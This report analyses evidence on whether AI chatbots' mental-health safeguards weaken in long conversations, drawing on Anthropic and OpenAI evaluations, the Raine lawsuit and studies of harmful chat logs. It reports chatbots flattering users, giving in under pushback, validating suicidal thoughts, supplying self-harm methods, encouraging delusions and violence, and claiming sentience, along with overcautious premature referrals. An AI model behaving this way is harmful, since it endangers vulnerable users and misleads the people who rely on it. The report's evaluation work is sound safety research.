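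A good reply to someone in acute danger may still get a high rating. Sharma and colleagues say that immediate safety should come before the user's autonomy in a crisis. A reply that firmly told someone to leave the house and call the police could be good advice and still look like Claude was making the person's decisions for them.

### A failure rate for personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a clearer example of a conditional failure rate. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate the result. About 639,000 conversations remained, and in about 38,000 of them (6%), people asked what they should do in their own lives. A model then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, for example by giving undeserved praise or by abandoning its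 position when the user objected.

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations about personal guidance. The rate was 25% when the subject was relationships and 38% when it was spirituality. Guidance conversations made up 6% of the sample, so Claude was sycophantic while giving guidance in about 0.5% of the whole sample. That isn't Claude's overall rate of sycophancy, because Anthropic did not grade the other 94% of conversations for it.

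Anthropic decided to work on relationships first, although the rate of sycophancy was higher for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations about guidance and had a rate of 25%, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (12% × 25% = 3%, out of 9%). Spirituality made up less than 5% of the conversations about guidance, according to the Indian news site ThePrint, so it accounted for at most about a fifth of the sycophantic ones. The average rate for all other subjects works out at around 5%.

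Anthropic also found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back against Claude, compared with 9% where the user didn't. Users pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21%) than in those about other subjects (15% on average). Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude gives in under pressure. That is plausible, but one of the grading criteria was whether Claude held its position when challenged, so Claude had an extra way to fail in conversations where the user pushed back.

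The figures aren't quite consistent, either. If users pushed back in about 16% of conversations, rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without would average about 10.4%, which is more than the reported overall rate of 9% even after allowing for rounding. Anthropic may have used a different set of conversations for the comparison.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The test replayed feedback conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, so it doesn't show that the 25% rate in ordinary traffic has fallen to 12.5%.

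## What have developers said about safeguards in long conversations?

OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It first did so in August 2025, on the day the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. It has since published better results for newer models, but the tests used difficult cases, so they don't show how often the safeguards fail in ordinary long conversations.

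### What OpenAI admitted in August 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several layers of protection for users in distress. Since early 2023, the company has trained its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. It also trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. Separate classifiers flag replies that go against the safety training, and the system blocks them. During very long sessions, ChatGPT suggests taking a break.

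OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline at first, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

The numbers that store a model's training don't normally change during a conversation, so "degrade" probably doesn't mean that the model gradually loses what it learned. The context does change, and something about the long history in it may make a bad reply more likely. OpenAI did not explain what that is.

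OpenAI gave no failure rate and did not say at what length the problem begins. "Long" could refer to the number of messages, the amount of text or the time that passes. OpenAI wrote only that the safeguards "can sometimes" be less reliable in long conversations, so it did not claim that every long conversation is riskier than a short one.

The hotline example could occur even if the risk per reply never rose, because risk accumulates over many replies. OpenAI's general claim that the safeguards themselves become less reliable goes further than this example.

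OpenAI admitted a second weakness, in the classifiers. Some content that the system should have blocked got through, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. A bad reply reaches the user only if the model writes it and the classifiers miss it:

rate of bad replies that users see = rate at which the model writes them × share that the classifiers miss

If the classifiers miss a fifth of the model's bad replies, and the model goes from writing bad replies 1% of the time to 3% in long conversations, the rate users see would rise from 0.2% to 0.6%. The increase would be larger if the classifiers also missed a larger share in long conversations, but OpenAI did not discuss whether they do.

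### The Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that OpenAI published its post the same day as the suit. The post mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" but not the Raines.

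According to the family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT at first encouraged him to think positively and later gave him information about suicide methods. That sequence resembles OpenAI's hotline example.

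OpenAI denies responsibility. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company argued in its answer to the complaint that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also argued that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he got around its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as developing a fictional character. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In remarks carried by ThePrint, he objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

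Both sides could be right about the replies, since ChatGPT could have referred Adam to help more than 100 times and still given some very bad replies. We also don't know how many replies called for a referral. ChatGPT may have given one in 100 of 150 such replies, or in 100 of 1,500. The complete chat logs could be used to count them. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of that material sealed.

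Even complete logs might not show whether conversation length caused the failures, because Adam's condition and his requests could both have changed over those months. A single case that became known because of how it ended also can't show how often long conversations go wrong.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined the case with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026 and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported combining the cases, and Matthew Raine opposed it. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that there were about two dozen lawsuits by July, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years.

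The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (December 1, 2026) reported 33 coordinated lawsuits. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Their main allegation, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products.

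In their petition for coordination, plaintiffs' lawyers attribute long conversations partly to ChatGPT's design, which they allege fosters dependency through sycophancy, a persistent memory of intimate details and an "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". If they are right, the same features could lengthen conversations and make replies worse. Long conversations would then have a higher failure rate even if length itself did no harm.

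### Over 95% reliability on difficult cases

In October 2025, two months after the admission, OpenAI reported progress on long conversations. It had built a new test of long conversations based on realistic scenarios, chosen because its models were especially likely to fail in them. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations.

The meaning of that figure depends on the unit, which OpenAI did not state. Suppose that the test conversations have 20 turns each and that failures are independent:

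| What 95% counts | Failure rate per reply | Conversations with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies | 5% | 64% |
| Conversations with no bad reply | 0.26% | 5% |

If OpenAI graded only the last reply in each conversation, as in a replay test, the figure would exclude any failures in earlier replies.

Because OpenAI selected conversations that were likely to go wrong, the failure rate in ordinary long conversations could be well below 5%. OpenAI's broader suicide and self-harm test used different cases, and OpenAI may have graded them differently, so that test's lower figure of 91% does not mean that ChatGPT is safer in long conversations than in others.

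The long-conversation test also seems to cover a narrow kind of failure. According to a chart caption in the post, the test evaluates conversations "asking for instructions for self-harm or suicide", and the October version of GPT-5 is safer and its safety "holds up better" over long conversations. A model could refuse every such request and still discourage someone from talking to their family, as the Raines allege GPT-4o did.

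### Recognizing risk that builds up

In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new evaluation methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It promised more details but gave no results. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) dealt with a somewhat different problem from the one OpenAI had admitted in August.

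In the August example, the user's suicidal intent is clear from the start, and ChatGPT eventually stops responding to it properly. The May post is about requests that look harmless unless the model connects them with something the user wrote earlier. For example, a user might write that they want revenge on a former colleague and, 50 messages later, ask how to find someone's home address. The second message alone could come from someone looking for an old friend. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use these earlier signs when deciding whether to refuse, calm the situation or guide the user toward support.

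If the user makes the second request in a new conversation, the model can't connect it to the first unless the application gives it the earlier information. OpenAI does this with short, factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which it calls safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from ChatGPT's general memory, which personalizes its replies. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary, how much history might be relevant and how long the model should take it into account.

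A wrong summary could make ChatGPT treat someone as dangerous or suicidal when they aren't. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries have small errors, or that about one in six is completely wrong and the rest are perfect. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. That is evidence against a widespread loss of quality, but an average over everyday chats could hide bad effects on a few users whose summaries were false.

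### What a 50% gain leaves unknown

OpenAI tested the updates on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations, it reported improvements of 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and 16% in harm-to-others cases. Across several conversations, it reported improvements of 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in harm-to-others cases for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

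OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after the updates, or say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. A relative gain of 50% could take the safe-response rate from 20% to 30% or from 64% to 96%, leaving a failure rate of 70% or 4%. A gain of 50 percentage points could take the safe-response rate from 45% to 95%.

The gains do put a limit on the earlier rates, because no safe-response rate can exceed 100%. If a rate rose by half and is now at most 100%, it was at most 67% before. The table applies the same reasoning to all four results, treating the gains as relative:

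| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible safe rate before | Lowest possible failure rate before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 14% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 28% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 34% |

If the gains are in percentage points, the minimum earlier failure rates would be higher, at 50% instead of 33% for the first row. These minimums would not hold if OpenAI meant that *failures* fell by these percentages, but it described the tests as measuring safe responses. The most natural reading is therefore that the model failed in at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm scenarios before the update.

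That is hard to reconcile with "over 95% reliability" unless the two tests measured different things, which they probably did. The October test appears to have used requests for self-harm instructions, which a model can often recognize as dangerous without context. The May scenarios required the model to notice that earlier messages had changed the meaning of a later one. The two tests may also have used different models.

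### Anthropic's evidence on length

Anthropic's evidence on length includes a finding by Sharma and colleagues that the potential for distorted beliefs grew over the course of most Claude conversations they rated moderate or severe. This is consistent with safeguards weakening as a conversation grows, but doesn't establish it. The finding describes only conversations with those ratings, which would often seem to have got worse even if most long conversations stayed the same or improved. To test whether risk rises with length, the researchers would also need to follow conversations that ended well. Anthropic's multi-turn tests include both kinds.

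## Do single-message tests understate failures in conversations?

Single-turn tests usually find fewer failures than multi-turn tests of the same model. In results Anthropic published in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 1.4% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 14% of multi-turn scenarios on the same subject. Some of that tenfold difference may come from failures that only occur in conversations, but the two tests also differ in what the user writes and in what counts as a good reply.

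### Three tests of the same models

Anthropic wrote the messages for the single-message test. In its multi-turn scenarios, the user reveals more as the conversation goes on. Its replay test used real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through the feedback button. Anthropic ran all three tests without a system prompt to see the models' underlying tendencies more clearly.

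| Appropriate replies | Single high-risk messages | Multi-turn scenarios | Replayed real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The three models score almost the same on single messages but differ widely in conversations. Sonnet 4.5 is 0.1 percentage points ahead of Opus 4.5 on single messages, but 8 points behind in multi-turn scenarios and 18 points behind in replayed conversations. Opus 4.1 is within 1.5 points of both newer models on single messages, but 55 points behind Opus 4.5 in replayed conversations. A developer with only the single-message scores could have concluded that all three models were about equally safe for someone in crisis.

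Anthropic considers the replay test the harder one because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Yet Opus 4.5 did better on it than in the multi-turn scenarios. One possible reason is that the replay test grades how the model continues from one point, while a multi-turn scenario gives it several chances to go wrong. The replayed conversations, which came from people who had chosen to send feedback, may also have been easier or harder than the invented ones.

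### Why the gap doesn't measure the effect of length

The 98.6% score covers only messages with a clear risk, such as a user in crisis asking for details of self-harm methods. Anthropic also wrote ambiguous messages, in which the user might be working on a story or hinting at real distress, but published no score for them. Obvious danger may be the easiest to recognize. The multi-turn scenarios varied in severity and urgency, so some of the extra failures may have come from cases the model would also have handled badly in a single message.

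The multi-turn test is also stricter. Its graders check whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and sharing too much. In the single-turn tests, Anthropic measures excessive refusals separately, on harmless messages, and Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of those. A model that is too cautious with people in distress could lose points in the multi-turn test and still score close to 100% on both single-turn measures.

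To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to keep the final message and the grading the same and change only the history before that message. Anthropic's comparison changes the history, the final message and the grading at once.

### Starting to flatter and failing to stop

Anthropic's sycophancy results differ even more between tests. In its multi-turn audit, which runs for dozens of exchanges, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. These scores are relative, so they don't show how often the models were sycophantic.

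In the replay test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations and did not select those in which Claude had replied badly. Some may therefore have needed little correction, so the result doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 is sycophantic in 90% of conversations. Even so, Anthropic acknowledged that, at face value, the results leave all three models with significant room for improvement.

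The audit and the replay test measure different conditional rates. The audit measures how sycophantic a model becomes in a conversation where it wrote every reply. The replay test measures how often it changes the direction of a conversation that may already contain flattery. A model could do well on the audit and badly on the replay test if it rarely starts flattering users but rarely stops once it has started.

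Anthropic attributes the low scores partly to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. Haiku may therefore score higher because it disagrees more readily in general, including with users who are right.

### A wider gap in the newest models

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the same two kinds of test under two conditions. The tests were run through the API, the interface for outside developers, with no system prompt, and on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, with its standard system prompt. The table shows the scores for suicide and self-harm.

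| Model | API: single messages | API: multi-turn | claude.ai: single messages | claude.ai: multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 100% | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 100% | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 99.82% | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 99.91% | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) | not available | not available |

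Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.7% of single messages and in 40% of conversations. The extra chances to fail in a conversation can't easily explain a gap that large. If every reply failed independently at the single-message rate, Fable 5.1 would need about 73 replies per conversation to fail in 40% of them. Mythos 5 would need about 186 to match its conversation failure rate of 46%, although both models took the same test.

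Different grading standards probably explain part of the gap. A single reply passes if it doesn't facilitate the harm, while a conversation passes only if Claude behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic's experts found that the model sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way to cope, by acknowledging that it can bring relief, and sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help. These statements always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to other people for support. Anthropic still considers the statements undesirable, but they are much less serious than giving someone a method, and a grader who looked only for facilitated harm might have passed these replies.

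The experts also saw failures that do depend on having a conversation. Across several policy areas, the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic says these patterns were not pervasive, but lists the model's ability to sustain its judgment over a long conversation as an area for improvement.

With the claude.ai system prompt, the gap for Fable 5.1 shrinks from 39 points to 6. Fable 5 shows a similar change, and Anthropic wrote in that model's system card that updates to the system prompt had largely dealt with its problems in this area. Before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic revised the prompt to address the weaknesses its experts had found, so the prompt may work better in these scenarios than in conversations generally.

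A broader evaluation found less benefit from consumer products. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator, published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of models from several developers. It found that, apart from banners that point to sources of help, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the API. This result covers many models and 14 kinds of behavior, so it's compatible with a large improvement for one company's models on one test.

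The multi-turn scores are also much less precise than the single-message scores. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, ± 14 points implies a sample of about 50 conversations, while Fable 5.1's single-message margin implies more than 2,000 replies. Most differences between models in the API multi-turn column are within the margins, but the difference between Fable 5.1's two API scores is far outside them.

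Readers can't compare the multi-turn scores in successive system cards to see whether Claude is improving. Anthropic warns that older models' scores change from card to card because it keeps updating the tests. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 94% and Opus 4.6 64%, and links the improvement to updated graders. Taken together, the scores of 86% for Opus 4.5, 64% for Opus 4.6, 94% for Mythos Preview and 60% for Fable 5.1 would suggest that Claude got much worse, then much better, then much worse again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, describes the mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

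Comparisons between companies have the same problem. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for that model, thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental health scores measure only whether a reply violated policy, not whether it helped or harmed the user. A reply that called self-harm a relief but urged the user to seek help might pass under that standard.

### One question asked 100 times

Single-turn tests are good at measuring how consistently a model answers one question. The journal *Psychiatric Services* published a study of this kind on August 26, 2025, the same day OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Ryan McBain of RAND, a research institute, and his colleagues wrote 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, which clinicians sorted into five levels of risk. According to HealthDay (2025), the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude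 and Gemini 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies.

The researchers recorded whether each chatbot answered directly. ChatGPT and Claude always did so for the questions with very low risk, and none of the three chatbots ever did for those with very high risk. Zero direct answers in 100 attempts is strong evidence that a chatbot rarely answers directly, though one that did so 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result.

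The chatbots' odds of answering directly were not statistically different for questions of low, medium or high risk than for those of very low risk. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were about one-eleventh of ChatGPT's.

A direct answer to a medium-risk question isn't necessarily a failure. A worried parent and someone planning an overdose could ask the same question about the dangers of a medication, and without earlier messages the model can judge only by the wording. The clinicians also rated the questions without knowing who was asking. Repeating a question 100 times shows how much the answers vary by chance, but it doesn't give the model any more information about the user.

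### Signals spread over many messages

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, tested what happens when the information arrives gradually. They wrote 30 daily messages from a user who slowly becomes psychotic. On day 1, the user is stressed about work and asks whether companies might be tracking personal data. By day 10, the user asks whether people "like myself" are targets of coordinated efforts to alter their thoughts. Many of the early messages would seem ordinary from someone who had just read an article about online privacy.

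The researchers sent the same messages in the same order to fifteen models. Four trained psychology students rated each of the 449 replies on a four-stage scale. At the lowest stage, the model takes the user's concerns at face value. At the third, it begins to treat them as possible signs of a mental health problem, which the researchers call clinical framing, and at the fourth it does so consistently.

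| Models | First day of clinical framing | Days on which the model advised less or no chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 3 to 6 | 23 to 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | 7 and 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 3, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | never | 0 |

A test that used only one of these messages could have missed most of the differences. Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each mentioned professional help once, on day 3, when the user described poor sleep and thoughts of being watched through devices. Neither mentioned it again as the delusions grew. A grader who saw only the day 3 replies would have given both models credit for a referral.

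The four models in the last row did change over the month, giving fewer factual explanations and more emotional support. At least one also offered much more psychological interpretation. Sterna and colleagues argue that these models responded to the user's decline by becoming more involved but never treated it as a possible illness. Each reply might differ only slightly from the one before, so the change is visible only across the whole conversation.

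Each model went through the script only once, so the study has no measure of chance variation. The messages were also fixed in advance, so every model received the same message on day 6 regardless of its reply on day 5. A real user might have calmed down after a good reply or become more convinced after a bad one.

### Requests that depend on earlier messages

Some requests are harmful only in light of earlier messages, like the request for a home address in OpenAI's example. Transluce found almost no cases of the newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. But the models would still help with creative writing even when details suggested that the writing was about the user's own death, and in a few cases they helped write farewell notes to loved ones. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task.

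A single-turn test can't grade the reply to such a request correctly for every context. Refusing to write a goodbye letter is too cautious if the user is changing jobs, but could be right if the user has described a plan for suicide.

Users may also disclose suicidal thoughts only after many turns, and then in passing or indirectly. For this reason, *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, simulates conversations of up to 30 turns. The grader rates whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, stayed supportive and was clear about the limits of AI.

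Belli and colleagues also note that a reply that is safe on its own can become harmful when the chatbot repeats it many times. Suppose a user describes feeling worse every day and the chatbot always responds with the same sympathetic paragraph. Each reply might pass a single-message test, but the conversation fails because the chatbot never asks whether the user is in danger.

### When the model withdraws

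Models can fail in long conversations in ways other than agreeing too much. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found that OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model, became less likely to invite further conversation as a user disclosed more risk factors for suicide. In the study, 43 volunteers, all mental health professionals or trainees, played fictional clients who mentioned one new risk factor in each message, such as a past suicide attempt or a feeling of hopelessness. The volunteers graded 829 of the model's replies.

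The researchers regard this as a hazard because a person in distress may feel dismissed and stop looking for help. A test that counts only harmful content would miss it, since a model that ends the discussion provides no dangerous information. Even a single-turn test that graded openness would miss the decline from one turn to the next.

The risk factors came in a different random order for each of the five fictional clients, so later messages were not systematically more serious than earlier ones. This rules out an explanation that Sterna and colleagues' script leaves open. But each new message added one risk factor to the history, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of the amount of risk in it. The experiment also covers only one model, which is much less capable than current commercial ones.

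### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Models can also do worse in conversations when no one is in distress. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split instructions for ordinary tasks, such as writing code, into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several turns. Across fifteen models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

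When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, the models did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so splitting the instruction into pieces was not the main problem. In conversations, the models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early and then rely on it even after the user supplied new information. Their best attempts were only slightly worse, but their results were much less consistent.

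The 39% reflects failures of competence in models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so it can't be applied to misbehavior or to current models. The mechanism could still matter for safety. For example, a model that decides early on that a user is writing a novel might keep assuming this after the user has given reasons to doubt it.

### When history helps

A longer history can also lead to better replies, because it gives the model more evidence about the user. In Sterna and colleagues' study, eleven of the fifteen models eventually recognized a possible mental health problem that they had not identified on the first day. Claude Opus 4.1 changed abruptly on day 21. A single-turn test using one ambiguous early message would not have detected these improvements.

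Single-turn tests can also overstate failures. When a message is ambiguous, asking what the user means may be a good reply, but a single-turn test ends before the user can answer. A strict grader might fail the reply for not including crisis resources, even if the model would have offered them one turn later. In a multi-turn test, the grader can see how the model responds to the user's answer.

Earlier recognition isn't always better, either. A test that rewarded the earliest referral would rank Claude Haiku 4.5 first, because on day 3 it recommended that the user stop talking to it and seek professional help. Sterna and colleagues call this premature because the user had so far described only stress, bad sleep and worries about surveillance, and might have benefited from reassurance and an explanation of how targeted advertising works.

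We also don't know how much of the improvement in the other models came from the conversation history. The user's messages became more explicit over the month, so a model might have recognized the danger in a late message without reading the earlier ones. Sterna and colleagues did not test the late messages on their own, so we can't tell whether the preceding weeks of conversation made recognition more likely or delayed it.

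## Do long conversations cause failures, or do vulnerable users have longer conversations?

Both are probably true to some degree, but the studies so far can't show how much each contributes. If a developer finds more failures in long conversations, there are at least four possible explanations:

- Length weakens the model. A long history makes a bad reply more likely, whoever the user is.
- Vulnerable users have longer conversations. People in distress may talk for longer and also raise subjects that the model handles badly.
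- Failures lengthen conversations. A user who gets flattery or agreement may stay, while one who gets an unwelcome answer may leave.
- Long conversations contain more replies, so more of them include a failure even if the risk per reply never changes.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) recounts that Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chatbot sessions in 2023, after acknowledging that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone. A cap helps if length itself makes the model more likely to fail, but if vulnerable users simply have longer conversations, the same failures could occur in shorter ones.

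### A 22-fold gap that length didn't cause

Suppose a developer grades only the last reply in each of 100,000 conversations, so that long conversations don't get extra chances to fail. Vulnerable users have 5,000 of these conversations, most of them long.

| Users | Short conversations | Failures | Long conversations | Failures | Failure rate at either length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90,000 | 90 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |
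| Vulnerable | 1,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 400 | 10% |
| All | 91,000 | 190 | 9,000 | 405 | differs by length |

The failure rate is 0.21% for short conversations (190 ÷ 91,000) and about 22 times higher, 4.5%, for long ones (405 ÷ 9,000). But among ordinary users, the failure rate is the same in short and long conversations, and the same is true among vulnerable users. The overall gap is due to confounding: vulnerable users, whose conversations fail more often, have 44% of the long conversations and only 1% of the short ones. If the developer made every conversation short and nothing else changed, there would still be 595 failures.

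Separating vulnerable users from ordinary ones removes the gap only if the developer can tell who is vulnerable. Suppose a classifier recognizes half of the vulnerable users and puts the rest with the ordinary ones. In that mixed group, 140 of 90,500 short conversations fail (0.15%), as do 205 of 7,000 long ones (2.9%). Long conversations still fail about 19 times as often, even though length has no effect in this example. A gap that remains after an analyst adjusts for distress is therefore weak evidence that length, the user or anything else is the cause, unless the measure of distress is very good.

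### When the failure comes first

A failure can also make a conversation longer. Suppose the model flatters the user in its first reply in 5% of conversations and never in later replies. After each turn, users who were flattered have a 5% chance of leaving, and the others have a 20% chance.

About 1% of the normal conversations continue past 20 turns (0.8²⁰), compared with 36% of those that began with flattery (0.95²⁰). As a result, 62% of the conversations longer than 20 turns contain flattery, but only 3% of the shorter ones do. Every failure happened in the first reply, but an analyst who saw only those two percentages might conclude that the model becomes sycophantic as conversations go on.

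The timing of the failures would reveal the mistake in this case. The mistake would be harder to spot if the model could flatter the user at any turn, because each flattering reply would extend the conversation and give the model more chances to flatter.

### Why adjusting for distress can mislead

Comparing users who are equally distressed can reduce confounding, but it can also hide a real effect of conversation length if the conversation itself caused the distress.

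Suppose 10,000 people start out calm, and researchers randomly assign half of them to short conversations and half to long ones. By the end, 2% of the people in short conversations and 20% of those in long ones are distressed. The model's last reply fails 10% of the time for distressed people and 0.1% of the time for everyone else. That makes about 15 failures in the short conversations and 104 in the long ones.

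The researchers assigned length at random, so length caused the difference. But an analyst who compared only people who were equally distressed at the end would find the same failure rate in long and short conversations, and would conclude that length was harmless. The table above shows the same pattern, though length had no effect there. The two cases differ in when the distress began, so researchers need to measure it before the conversation starts.

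Even that may not be enough for someone who talks to a chatbot every day, since last week's conversations could have contributed to today's distress. Sharma and colleagues rated vulnerability from the whole transcript, so their ratings can't show whether a user was already in crisis at the first message.

### What went with longer conversations in 19 people's logs

Moore and colleagues have some of the most detailed records of long conversations that ended badly. Their 19 participants had all reported harm, and were found through a survey, a support community called the Human Line Project and referrals from journalists. The logs contain 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has 14 messages and the longest has 5,067. Two participants account for 48% of all the messages.

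The researchers defined 28 behaviors of users and chatbots, including flattery, delusional claims, romantic or platonic attachment, and talk of suicide or violence. A language model labeled every message. After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It also tended to be longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

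This looks like evidence that romance keeps people talking, but the method can't show that. The researchers compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations, such as halfway through. A message halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50 messages after it, and one halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500. In general:

messages remaining = total length × (1 − fraction completed)

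At a given relative position in a conversation, the number of messages remaining depends only on the total length. The analysis therefore shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, but the result would be the same if romance emerged only after a conversation had become long. The paper's abstract suggests that such topics "could promote or result from" over-engagement. Its conclusion, however, states that relational themes promoted extremely long conversations, a causal claim that goes beyond the data.

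Differences between people could also explain the result. Among participants with more than one conversation, each person's median conversation length ranged from 6 to 196 messages. If the people who had romantic conversations also wrote more on every topic, romantic conversations would tend to be longer even if romance never prolonged a conversation. The researchers accounted for repeated messages from the same person when they calculated margins of error, but that doesn't remove the effect of differences between people.

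Selecting people who were harmed creates another problem. If either extremely long use or extremely bad replies can be enough to harm someone, harmed people with shorter conversations would tend to have had the worst replies. Such a sample could understate the link between length and failure, or even reverse it.

The logs also contain 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. Within the next three messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed the user to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Another 82 messages were about violence toward others. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of those cases and encouraged it in 33.3%.

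Those percentages are uncertain. Only three participants wrote five or more suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more violent ones. People checked the users' messages by hand, but the language model's labels for the chatbot's replies were less reliable. In a validation sample, human annotators confirmed only 3 of 10 replies that the model had flagged as facilitating self-harm, and 3 of 10 for violence. They confirmed more of the labels for romantic interest (11 of 12) and claims of sentience (13 of 14).

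### Does the chatbot influence the user, or only the reverse?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same set of messages to study who was influencing whom. They found that delusional messages from the chatbot helped to predict delusional messages from the user, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot.

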